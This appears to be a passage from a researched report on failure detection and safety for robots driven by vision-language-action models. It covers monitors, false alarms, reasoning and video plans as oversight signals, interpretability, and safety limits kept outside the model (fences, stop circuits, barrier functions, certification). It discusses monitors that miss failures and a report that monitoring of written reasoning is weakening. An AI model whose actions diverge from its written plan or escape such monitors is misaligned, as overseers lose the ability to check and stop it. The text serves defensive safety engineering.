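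Labelling a whole run as a failure also trains the detector to treat the good movements before the mistake as bad. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, avoid this by training the detector to give the most suspicious moment of a failed run a higher score than any moment of a successful one. The detector's alarms came close to the point where human annotators thought the failure began. The method was 13.1% more accurate than a monitor that used a vision-language model, and over 2,000 times faster.

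### Early warning or elapsed time

Many of these results may look better than they are because of how researchers end a test. A successful run normally stops as soon as the task is done, while a failed run continues until time runs out. A detector could therefore identify most failures from elapsed time alone, by flagging any run that is still going shortly before the time limit.

*EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared a published detector called FIPER with such a clock, which had no access to the cameras or the robot. FIPER checks for unfamiliar images and for disagreement among possible movements. In a task that required pushing a T-shaped block, FIPER flagged 98.3% of the failures but also gave false alarms in 55.9% of the successful runs. The clock flagged every failure and gave false alarms in 5.9% of the successful runs. On four of five tasks, the clock was at least as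 good as FIPER by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successful runs not flagged.

A test with 816 new runs of an NVIDIA policy then confirmed the cause. Changing only the rule for when a run ended raised the clock's balanced accuracy from 50% (chance) to 96.5%.

A fairer test compares only runs that are still going at the same moment, so that elapsed time can't help tell failures from successes. A quarter of the way to the time limit, FIPER's balanced accuracy was between 53% and 67% on the four tasks where the researchers could measure it. Scores that give more credit for earlier alarms also reduce the clock's advantage, and by one such score the clock was never significantly better than FIPER. *SAFE* cut all the runs of a task to the length of the shortest, which removes most of that advantage.

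Cameras may add less to these warnings than expected. In a further test with 1,248 runs, Li, Fan and colleagues added images to a monitor that already had the elapsed time and the robot's position and movements. The images raised the ROC-AUC by 0.35 percentage points, less than the 2 points the researchers had set beforehand as the minimum useful gain. The movements already reflect some of what the cameras showed, so this doesn't mean that vision is useless to a monitor. The test covered only two simulated tasks.

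### False alarms and lead times

An alarm must come while the robot can still recover. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured this by saving a simulation at many points during each run, restarting it from each point several times and counting how often the robot went on to succeed. They also tested simple monitors, including one that counts how long it has been since the gripper last moved more than a centimetre between checks. They set it to give false alarms in 5% of successful runs. On altered LIBERO tasks with a limit of 220 steps, it gave these results:

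| | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that set off the alarm | 87.9% | 51.9% |
| Successful runs with a false alarm | 7.3% | 7.0% |
| Average step of the alarm in failed runs | 133 | 129 |
| Failures that had any point from which the policy could probably still succeed by carrying on | 14 of 66 | 25 of 55 |
| Median last such point | Step 44 | Step 90 |

In runs where a robot controlled by OpenVLA-OFT dropped an object, the last good chance to recover typically came 34 steps before the drop, so a person waiting for a visible mistake would have been too late. Late alarms are not entirely due to flaws in the monitors, because the chance to recover often disappears so early that an alarm at a random time would also miss it in about 73% of cases. A scripted recovery, in which the arm stopped and backed away before trying again, raised the number of OpenVLA-OFT failures with a usable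 recovery point from 14 to 33.

When failures are rare, even a monitor with a low false-alarm rate can raise more false alarms than real ones. Suppose the bracket-picking arm handles 500 brackets a day and fails with 20 of them. A monitor with OpenVLA-OFT's rates would catch about 18 of the failures and interrupt 35 of the 480 successes, so about two in three alarms would be false.

False alarms can also be much more common on tasks the detector was not trained on. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues built a detector in the style of *SAFE* and again aimed for a 5% false alarm rate. On new tasks the rate was 26.5%, which would mean 127 unnecessary interruptions a day for the arm.

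The study calculates how many false alarms would be worth tolerating if each alarm made the robot stop and start again. It counts a reset as 1 unit and a typical successful attempt as 0.1. On that scale, a failed attempt that runs to the time limit is about 0.23. In 100 attempts with OpenVLA-OFT, about 14 fail, so a perfect detector that stopped each failing attempt immediately would save about 3.1 units. Each false alarm adds between 1.1 and 1.3 units for the reset and the repeated work, so false alarms in about 3% of the 86 successful attempts would cancel the savings. None of the monitors reliably saved anything with the two stronger policies, though the *SAFE*-style detector sometimes did with a weaker policy that failed more often.

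This calculation covers lost time but leaves out injuries. If a failure could crush somebody's fingers, stopping it is worth far more than 0.23, and a company should accept many more false alarms. Still, the calculation explains why a factory manager might be tempted to switch such a monitor off.

Published lead times can also be misleading. *ReAP* (2026) measures how long before the failure an alarm came, as a share of the whole run, but averages only over the failures the detector caught. A detector that catches a few obvious failures very early can therefore have a long average lead and still miss most of the others. *ReAP* found this pattern with one version of *SAFE*, which warned earlier but caught a limited share of failures. FIPER had higher balanced accuracy, but its alarms came late.

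### Written reasoning

Gemini Robotics 1.5 can generate a text description of its next action before the robot moves. When the humanoid Apollo was packing a bag, the model generated text stating that the next step was to pick up a water bottle with the right hand, then described the arm movements. When the bottle slipped and landed near the left hand, the next line of text was about picking it up with that hand. A person or program monitoring the text could detect a bad plan before the arm carried it out.

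This helps only if the movements follow the text. Google DeepMind reports that the robot made noticeably more progress on long tasks when it wrote its reasoning first, which suggests that the text has some effect, although the extra computation might also help regardless of the words. The report gives examples of movements that matched the text but doesn't say how often they matched. A direct test would keep the image the same, change "left hand" to "right hand" in the robot's own text, and count how often the robot moved the other arm.

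That test is worth running because the model may ignore its own written step. The step reaches the part that produces movements as text, just as a user's instruction does, and several vision-language-action models (VLAs) largely ignored instructions when the scene suggested a familiar movement. A step such as "Left arm moves forward" also doesn't specify speed or force.

Developers of language models have relied more heavily on monitoring written reasoning, but the UK AI Security Institute found in December 2026 that this monitoring was weakening. That also matters for robots that use a frontier model as their planner. Written reasoning is less useful for checking the vision-language-action (VLA) model below the planner. A language model working on a long proof can use text to keep track of its work, so the text may show much of how it reached the result. Closing a gripper requires no words,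 so reading a robot's text has always been a limited way to check its movements. However, the robot's sensors can measure the speed and force of a movement without relying on anything the model writes.

### Predicted video as a plan

World action models predict a video of the planned movement, which gives a picture of it that text can't. Ye and colleagues found that the movements of one such model, DreamZero, closely matched its predicted video, even when the video showed a bad plan. Most of its failures came from errors in the video. If the video shows the gripper closing beside a bracket it is supposed to grip, a checker could raise an alarm before the arm gets there.

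The lead time is short because each chunk lasts 1.6 seconds and the system produces a new one about every 0.15 seconds. A vision-language model that needs a second to judge a clip would usually be judging a plan the robot had already replaced.

Making DreamZero faster makes its video less useful to a checker. Ye and colleagues trained the fastest version to choose good movements while the video is still mostly noise, and some newer models don't produce a finished video at all.

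A predicted video can be clear and still be wrong. If the model predicts that a gripper will lift a bracket, the video shows success even when the real bracket is about to slip. A monitor can compare the prediction with the real images, and a large difference is good evidence that something has gone wrong. But as Li, Fan and colleagues point out, the monitor can make this comparison only once the matching image has arrived, so the warning comes after the event has begun.

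### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research tries to find out what a network's internal activity represents and how it affects the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), presented at the Conference on Robot Learning, brought a method from language models to robots. Part of each layer in these networks adds together many fixed lists of numbers:

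layer output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …

Each vector v is fixed after training, but its weight m depends on the current input. The model also represents the tokens in its vocabulary as vectors, so the researchers could find the words closest to each v. Some v vectors corresponded to ideas such as speed or "up".

The researchers then changed the activity along these directions while the robot was working, and its movements changed accordingly. This is stronger evidence than a detector's score because it shows that activity along these directions affects movement, not just that the two are correlated. A developer could use the technique to make a robot gentler near people without retraining it. But increasing activity along a "slow" direction doesn't guarantee that the robot will stay below a given speed, whereas a conventional controller can enforce a speed limit.

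Later work has looked for features with sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a model's activity with only a few active features at a time. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* notes that this method produces a separate set of features for each model, which makes similar concepts hard to compare across models. A company that updated its robot's model might have to identify the features again. The study also traces the problem of ignored instructions to the part of the network that turns its internal activity into movements.

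*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) uses activation patching, among other methods, to study π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model with two instructions, such as "pick up the bracket" and "leave the bracket", copies the activity at one point in the model from one run into the other, and checks whether the movement changes. If it does, that point carries information that affects the movement. The paper also cites a finding that averaging activity over all the tokens destroys information the movements depend on, even when the average looks like an accurate summary.

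Action experts that use flow matching or the closely related diffusion method are particularly hard to interpret. They output joint positions, so researchers can't use a vocabulary to look up what a direction in the activations means. They also make several passes for each chunk of actions, starting from noise, and the same activity might relate to the choice of path in an early pass and to a small correction in the last one. The starting noise is random, so the movement can differ between two trials of the same scene, and a researcher has to keep the noise the same to know what caused a difference.

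Park and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by reading the action expert only at its last step, just before it outputs the movement. That was enough to predict failure in π0 and π0.5. Their detector can warn an operator that the arm is probably about to miss the bracket, but can't show whether the cause is a poor image, a stale chunk or an instruction that had no effect.

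## Factories and warehouses, and safety limits outside the model

Engineers have protected people from factory robots for decades without being able to predict failures from a network's internal activity. They assume that the program controlling an arm could command any movement its motors can make, so they add equipment, such as fences, that keeps people away or stops the arm whatever the program commands. This equipment works just as well when the program is a learned policy. Protecting people is harder when a company removes the fence so that robots and people can share a floor.

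### Fences, scanners and stop circuits

The simplest protection for the bracket-picking arm is a fence with a gate. Opening the gate stops the arm, and somebody outside has to press a reset button before it can start again. Where a fence would block the flow of goods, a laser scanner near the floor can detect a person's legs instead. To program the arm from inside the fence, a technician switches it to a manual mode that limits it to 250 millimetres per second.

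The gate and scanner are connected to a separate safety controller, not to the computer that runs the policy. The safety controller can stop a machine in three ways:

- A category 0 stop cuts the power at once, and springs clamp the brakes onto the arm's joints.
- A category 1 stop slows the machine under control and then cuts the power.
- A category 2 stop slows the machine under control and leaves the power on.

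Standards grade these circuits by how often they may fail in a way that leaves people unprotected. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the safety controller in Digit, a humanoid robot, meets "performance level d". This level allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours, or about 114 years, of continuous use. An engineer can estimate the rate from the failure rates of relays and chips, and lower it by duplicating parts. Nobody can do the same calculation for a VLA, and the failure detectors described earlier are far less reliable than this level requires.

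### Recorded injuries

*How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) begins with an accident at a Ford factory in Michigan in January 1979. Robots there fetched parts from shelves. The inventory system had a fault that day, and a worker, Robert Williams, climbed into the racks to get parts by hand. A robot struck and killed him. Historians usually count this as the first death caused by a robot.

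Such deaths have remained rare. Larry Layne, of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, searched the official census of workplace deaths and found 41 that involved robots between 1992 and 2017, or about 1.6 a year. Fixed robots accounted for 83%, and many of the victims were doing maintenance. An analysis of severe injuries that employers reported to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, found 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022. Fixed robots mostly amputated fingers or fractured heads and torsos, while mobile robots mostly broke legs and feet. These reports leave out milder injuries and those in states that run their own safety agencies.

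Nearly all of these machines were conventional robots, and many worked behind fences. The low numbers are therefore evidence that the fences work, but little evidence about the safety of a learned robot without one. In South Korea in 2023, a robot that lifted boxes of peppers crushed a technician who was inspecting it, apparently because its sensors failed to distinguish him from a box. A perception error can kill someone even when the robot's movements are conventional.

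Official statistics have no category for robots controlled by learned models, so nobody can use those statistics to calculate an injury rate for these robots. There are individual allegations, such as a November 2025 lawsuit in which Figure's former head of product safety claimed that the company's humanoids were strong enough to fracture a skull and that one had malfunctioned and gashed a steel refrigerator door. Figure rejected the allegations and said it had dismissed the engineer for poor performance.

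Operating hours don't yet show that these robots are safe around people. Agility's robots have worked more than 65,000 hours, according to *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (Claims Journal, 2026). By the 3/n rule, even a record with no injuries would show only that the rate is below about one injury per 22,000 hours, or roughly 11 years of full-time work for one person. The Digit models that logged most of those hours also worked behind barriers.

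### How far away a person must be

Barriers take up a lot of space. Claims Journal quotes Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, as saying that nobody can put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needs its own "10-by-20 plexiglass set of walls". If those figures are in feet, the enclosures would cover 30,000 square feet.

The alternative is to measure how far away people are and stop the robot before anyone can reach it. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), gives a formula for the smallest safe gap. ISO moved its contents into the main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025. In simplified form:

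S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z

S is the protective distance. The person walks at speed v_h during the system's reaction time T_r and the robot's stopping time T_s. The robot keeps moving at speed v_r until the system reacts, then travels the braking distance B. C is an allowance for how far the person can reach past the sensor before it detects them, and Z covers errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

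Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards an arm moving at 1 metre per second. If the system reacts in 0.1 seconds and the arm takes 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop, the gap before allowances is:

1.6 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.89 metres

The allowance C can be larger. For a scanner near the floor, a related standard sets it at up to 1.2 metres, because a person leaning forward can reach well beyond their feet.

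If a large model needed another 0.5 seconds to decide whether to stop, the person and the robot, approaching each other at a combined 2.6 metres per second, would need another 1.3 metres between them. This would bring the required gap to 2.19 metres. Engineers therefore keep such models out of the control path that stops the robot. Ando (2026), in *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics*, argues for designing the whole system this way, with authority over safety kept separate from the model that chooses movements.

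Slowing the robot down reduces the space it needs. At half the speed and with the same braking force, the arm stops in half the time and a quarter of the distance, so the gap falls from 0.89 to 0.49 metres. A scanner can use two zones, slowing the arm when someone enters the outer one and stopping it when they enter the inner one.

### Limits on force

Some robots may touch people, provided they can't hit hard enough to hurt them. For a brief blow, ISO/TS 15066 estimates the force by assuming that the body compresses like a spring and absorbs all the energy of the collision:

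F = v√(μk)

Here v is the speed at which the person and the robot meet, k is the stiffness of the body part that is hit, and μ combines the moving masses of the person and the robot. The specification treats a chest as a 40-kilogram mass with a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, and allows a brief force of up to 280 newtons. If the robot's arm and its load have an effective mass of 12 kilograms, μ is 40 × 12 / 52, or 9.2 kilograms, and the highest permitted speed is about 0.58 metres per second.

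This calculation assumes a blunt contact. The same arm at the same speed could badly injure somebody if it were holding scissors, because the force would act on a much smaller area. An engineer knows which tool and part a conventional robot will hold and can assess both beforehand. A general-purpose robot may pick up anything within reach, so its owner has to either restrict which objects are there or set the speed for the most dangerous one.

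### Control barrier functions

A safety filter can correct a movement instead of stopping the machine. Many filters use a control barrier function, h(x), a formula that gives a positive number when the machine's state, x, is safe and a negative number when it is not. The safe set consists of every state where h(x) ≥ 0. If the bracket-picking arm's gripper must stay 0.1 metres from a wall and d is its distance from that wall, then h = d − 0.1. The filter allows only movements that satisfy:

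dh/dt ≥ −αh

The left side is the rate of change of h, and α is a positive number chosen by an engineer. If α is 2 per second, a gripper with 0.5 metres to spare can approach the wall at up to 1 metre per second. With 0.1 metres to spare, the limit falls to 0.2 metres per second, and with nothing to spare the gripper can't approach at all. Even at the fastest permitted approach, h shrinks as e⁻ᵅᵗ and never reaches zero, so a gripper that starts in the safe set stays there.

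Among the allowed movements, the filter picks the one closest to what the policy proposed:

minimise ‖a − a_policy‖²  subject to  dh/dt ≥ −αh

Suppose the gripper has 0.1 metres to spare, and the policy outputs a speed of 1 metre per second towards the wall and 0.3 metres per second along it. The filter cuts the speed towards the wall to 0.2 metres per second and does not change the speed along it.

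People are harder to handle than walls because their movement also changes h. If somebody walks towards the gripper at 1.6 metres per second when it has 0.5 metres to spare, the rule allows the gap to close at only 1 metre per second, so the gripper has to back away at 0.6 metres per second. If a shelf behind the gripper blocks it, no movement satisfies the rule and the guarantee no longer holds. This kind of filter can supplement the protective distance but can't replace it.

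### A filter for vision-language-action models

*VLSA* describes AEGIS, which adds such a filter to an existing VLA without retraining it. A model that processes images and text uses the instruction and a camera image to identify the single object most likely to be in the way, such as a red milk carton. A second model finds that object in the image, and depth sensors locate it in space. AEGIS then encloses the object and the robot's gripper in ellipsoids (stretched spheres) and uses a control barrier function to keep the two apart. The correction takes 0.356 milliseconds per step, less than 2% of the time the whole system takes.

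The researchers tested it on 1,600 simulated attempts in which they had placed an obstacle near the target or directly in the arm's path. The table compares π0.5 alone with π0.5 and the filter:

| Tasks | No collision: π0.5 alone | No collision: with AEGIS | Task completed: π0.5 alone | Task completed: with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied layouts | 14.0% | 68.0% | 59.3% | 68.5% |
| Varied goals | 20.0% | 76.5% | 60.0% | 82.8% |
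| Varied objects | 18.0% | 71.3% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Long tasks | 16.5% | 59.8% | 54.3% | 46.3% |
| Average | 17.1% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 67.5% |

Avoiding collisions usually helped the robot finish the job, because a carton it knocks over may hide the object it needs. On long tasks, however, the success rate fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. With 400 attempts per group, that drop is probably not due to chance. The filter sometimes pushed the arm into positions that were rare in the training data, such as unusually high ones, and π0.5 couldn't recover.

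*VLSA* includes a proof that the gripper won't hit the obstacle, but collisions still occurred in 31% of attempts. The proof assumes that the ellipsoids enclose the obstacle and the gripper. In practice, the system sometimes picked the wrong obstacle, misjudged its position or underestimated its size. The filter also protects only the gripper, so the arm's elbow could hit things. The researchers leave protecting the whole arm and avoiding fast-moving obstacles to future work. They also tried AEGIS on a real arm, where it avoided obstacles that π0.5 hit, but the paper doesn't say how many trials they ran.

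### Limits learned from images

An engineer can write a formula for the distance to a carton, but not for a bag that is about to spill. In 2025, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Delft University of Technology built a filter for such cases by learning the limit from images. People label recorded images as failures or not, and a network learns a margin, ℓ, that is negative when something has gone wrong. A world model then predicts what will follow from each movement, and a further network estimates:

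V(z) = max over future movements of the lowest ℓ that will occur

Here z is the world model's summary of the current images. If V is positive, at least one way of continuing avoids failure. The filter leaves the policy in control while V stays above a threshold, and otherwise switches to the movements that keep V highest. In one test, the filter kept a real robot arm from spilling sweets as it lifted an open bag of them.

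The mathematics is as strict as it is for a wall, but every quantity in it is now an estimate. If the world model was never trained on a torn bag, V may be high just before the sweets fall out. A later version therefore treats predictions as unsafe when the world model is too uncertain about them. In general terms, Or describes the same precaution as allowing a movement only if it respects the limits in every situation consistent with the sensor readings. In his warehouse example, the robot was moving at 1.2 metres per second and had only 0.8 metres of floor that it could rely on. A filter with that information could have slowed the robot to 1 metre per second instead of stopping it, since at that speed it needs only 0.76 metres to stop.

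### Harm that geometry can't express

If the bracket-picking arm were moved to a recycling plant and emptied a bottle of bleach into a bin of acid, it would release chlorine gas, even if its speed, force and distance from every object were all within their limits. As Or acknowledges, a barrier function can't determine whether an action makes sense, whether the site's rules permit it or whether the robot's picture of the world is correct.

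Factories usually deal with such hazards by reducing them to a condition a simple device can check. A barcode reader could keep the lid of the acid bin locked unless the bottle has the right code, regardless of what the policy does. But somebody has to think of each hazard and install a lock for it, which is practical for ten bins but not for everything a general-purpose robot might pick up in a year.

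For the rest, developers rely on models that understand meaning, which fail at the rates reported earlier. In their survey of VLA safety, Li and colleagues describe a choice between fast filters based on geometry and slow reasoning about meaning, with some newer, lighter checks in between. A robot can use both, because it usually has several seconds to consider whether to pick up the bleach but only a tenth of a second to avoid a hand.

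### When stopping is dangerous

Cutting the power makes a robot arm safe because its brakes hold it without electricity, but a humanoid without power falls over. ISO uses this to define a class of robots with "actively controlled stability", which also includes four-legged robots and machines that balance on wheels.

If a 70-kilogram humanoid falls and its centre of mass drops by 0.7 metres, it releases about 480 joules, more than 200 times the energy of the 12-kilogram arm moving at its permitted speed. A humanoid 1.7 metres tall can also land on somebody standing outside the protective distance of 0.89 metres.

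Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes an early version of Digit that had only a remote emergency stop. Engineers therefore added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell whenever it lost contact with the controller. They then put a safety controller on board and gave Digit a category 1 stop. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that this stop keeps the motors powered until the robot has come to rest without falling. The company still didn't consider these changes enough to let people work next to Digit.

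Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, is meant to work without barriers. It detects people nearby and stops or sits down to avoid a collision, and it warns them with lights and sounds before it moves. But if sitting down took 1.5 seconds instead of the arm's 0.3, the protective distance would grow from 0.89 to 2.81 metres before allowances.

A controlled stop also needs a working battery, motors, sensors and balance software, any of which may be what failed. Brakes that clamp when the power goes off don't need any of these. Claims Journal describes legged humanoids as less predictable and riskier near people than similar wheeled machines. So where the floor is flat, a company can avoid much of the problem by buying a robot with a wide wheeled base.

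### When a learned model detects the person

A laser scanner stops the arm for a person, a pallet or a falling box without having to recognise which it is. This makes it dependable but causes many unnecessary stops. A camera with a neural network can tell people from pallets, but a fixed limit, such as 0.89 metres, then protects a person only if the network detects them.

If ten people an hour approach a robot and the network completely misses one in 10,000, it will miss one person every 1,000 hours on average. That is a thousand times the rate of dangerous failures that performance level d allows.

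NVIDIA's Halos for Robotics is a set of computer hardware, software and inspection services for robot safety. Dotson (2026), in *Nvidia introduces Halos for Robotics to bridge the physical AI safety gap*, reports that the company launched it on 22 June with Agility as the first user. Agility's Digit 5 robot uses the Halos computer to detect people. According to NVIDIA, the computer's chip contains a "safety island" with its own power, clock and connections, so a crash in the AI software needn't affect the part that commands a stop.

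Halos can also use cameras mounted in the building. NVIDIA gives the example of a driverless forklift loading a trailer, whose sensors repeatedly wrongly register the walls and cargo as obstacles. The building's cameras track everyone in the loading area. When the forklift is in the trailer and the area is clear, the system switches off the forklift's safety sensors so that it can work at full speed, then switches them back on if a worker steps into the area.

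A separate monitor checks the camera images for blocked lenses, lost connections and conditions unlike the training data, such as dimmed lights. If it finds any, it turns the forklift's sensors back on. The system also discards information that arrives late. These precautions are sensible, but missing a person has worse consequences here than in a conventional design, where the forklift's own sensors can still detect someone an extra sensor misses. In the trailer, the miss keeps those sensors switched off. The safety island would then apply the correct rule to incorrect information, and the monitor would help only if it could recognise the cause of the miss.

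TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, has inspected the forklift example as a safety concept, which does not certify a finished product. It was still inspecting the robot hardware and software for "certification readiness", according to CyberGuy's *Humanoid robots just got a workplace safety system*. Customers can have NVIDIA's accredited laboratory check how they have built Halos into their robots, then take its report to an outside body for the final certificate. This saves repeated work, but NVIDIA does the first inspection of products that contain its own parts.

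Google's planner, ER 2, can stop a robot when somebody comes close, and Hansen and Xu found that it restarted a humanoid by itself once the area was clear. In a fenced cell, somebody outside normally has to confirm that nobody is still inside before the robot restarts. ER 2 relies on camera images instead, so a person crouching out of view behind a shelf could be in danger. Google DeepMind describes a similar function in an earlier model as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The function is useful as an additional layer, because stopping the robot early means that the certified safety circuit has to act less often.

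### Standards and law in late 2026

No finished international safety standard covers robots that have to balance. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) says that work on one, ISO 25785-1, began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would mean publication around mid-2028. By June 2026, a draft had gone to the committee for comments. The standard applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, not to shops or homes. A planned second part will cover how companies install the robots. Germany's standards body, DIN, lists a project begun in January 2026 to adopt ISO 25785-1 as a European standard. ISO is drafting a separate standard, ISO 26058-1, for industrial mobile robots that don't need to balance.

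Robot makers write much of the material in safety standards. Agility helps lead the work on ISO 25785-1, and Novanta, which sells robot components, also takes part. These companies know the machines best, but they also have an interest in rules that their products can meet. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, reports that researchers have been slow to apply existing standards.

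China is planning standards on a larger scale. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft plan to produce the standards by 2028. They would include methods for grading what a humanoid can do and a unique identifier for each robot. Identifiers could eventually help fill the gap in injury data, because an accident report could then be linked to a particular robot model and its software. In the United States, OSHA has traditionally applied its general machine-guarding rules to robots, and companies follow the ISO standards voluntarily or because customers demand it.

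The European Union's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Manufacturers can still certify most machines themselves, but they will need an outside body to assess any safety function that relies on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The wording clearly covers a person detector that keeps learning after installation, but lawyers can still dispute whether it covers one that the developer trains and freezes before installing it.

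### Retrained software

The effect of retraining on a certificate depends on which part of the robot changes. A warehouse that retrains only the policy keeps the fence, scanner and stop circuit that the inspector approved. Developers can therefore update the policy every week without proving anything new about the brakes, which is a great practical advantage of keeping safety outside the model. The warehouse still has to review its risk assessment for the job, because a robot that has learned to use a box cutter poses a danger that the old assessment didn't include.

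A person detector is part of the safety function, so retraining it falls under IEC 61508, the general standard for safety electronics and software. The standard requires an engineer to analyse the effects of a change and repeat the affected tests. This is manageable when a few lines of code change, but retraining can alter every parameter in a network, so every test may need repeating. A specification for AI in safety functions, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is still in preparation. Agility, which is contributing to it, wants developers to measure how often a model fails and why, and to keep checking it after installation in case its performance drifts.

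The EU regulation also requires machines to log each version of safety software uploaded after sale and to keep that record for five years after the upload. A change counts as a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer didn't plan for it and it either creates a new hazard or raises an existing risk enough to need new protection. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. A warehouse that retrains a robot on its own recordings could therefore become responsible for certifying a machine it bought from someone else.
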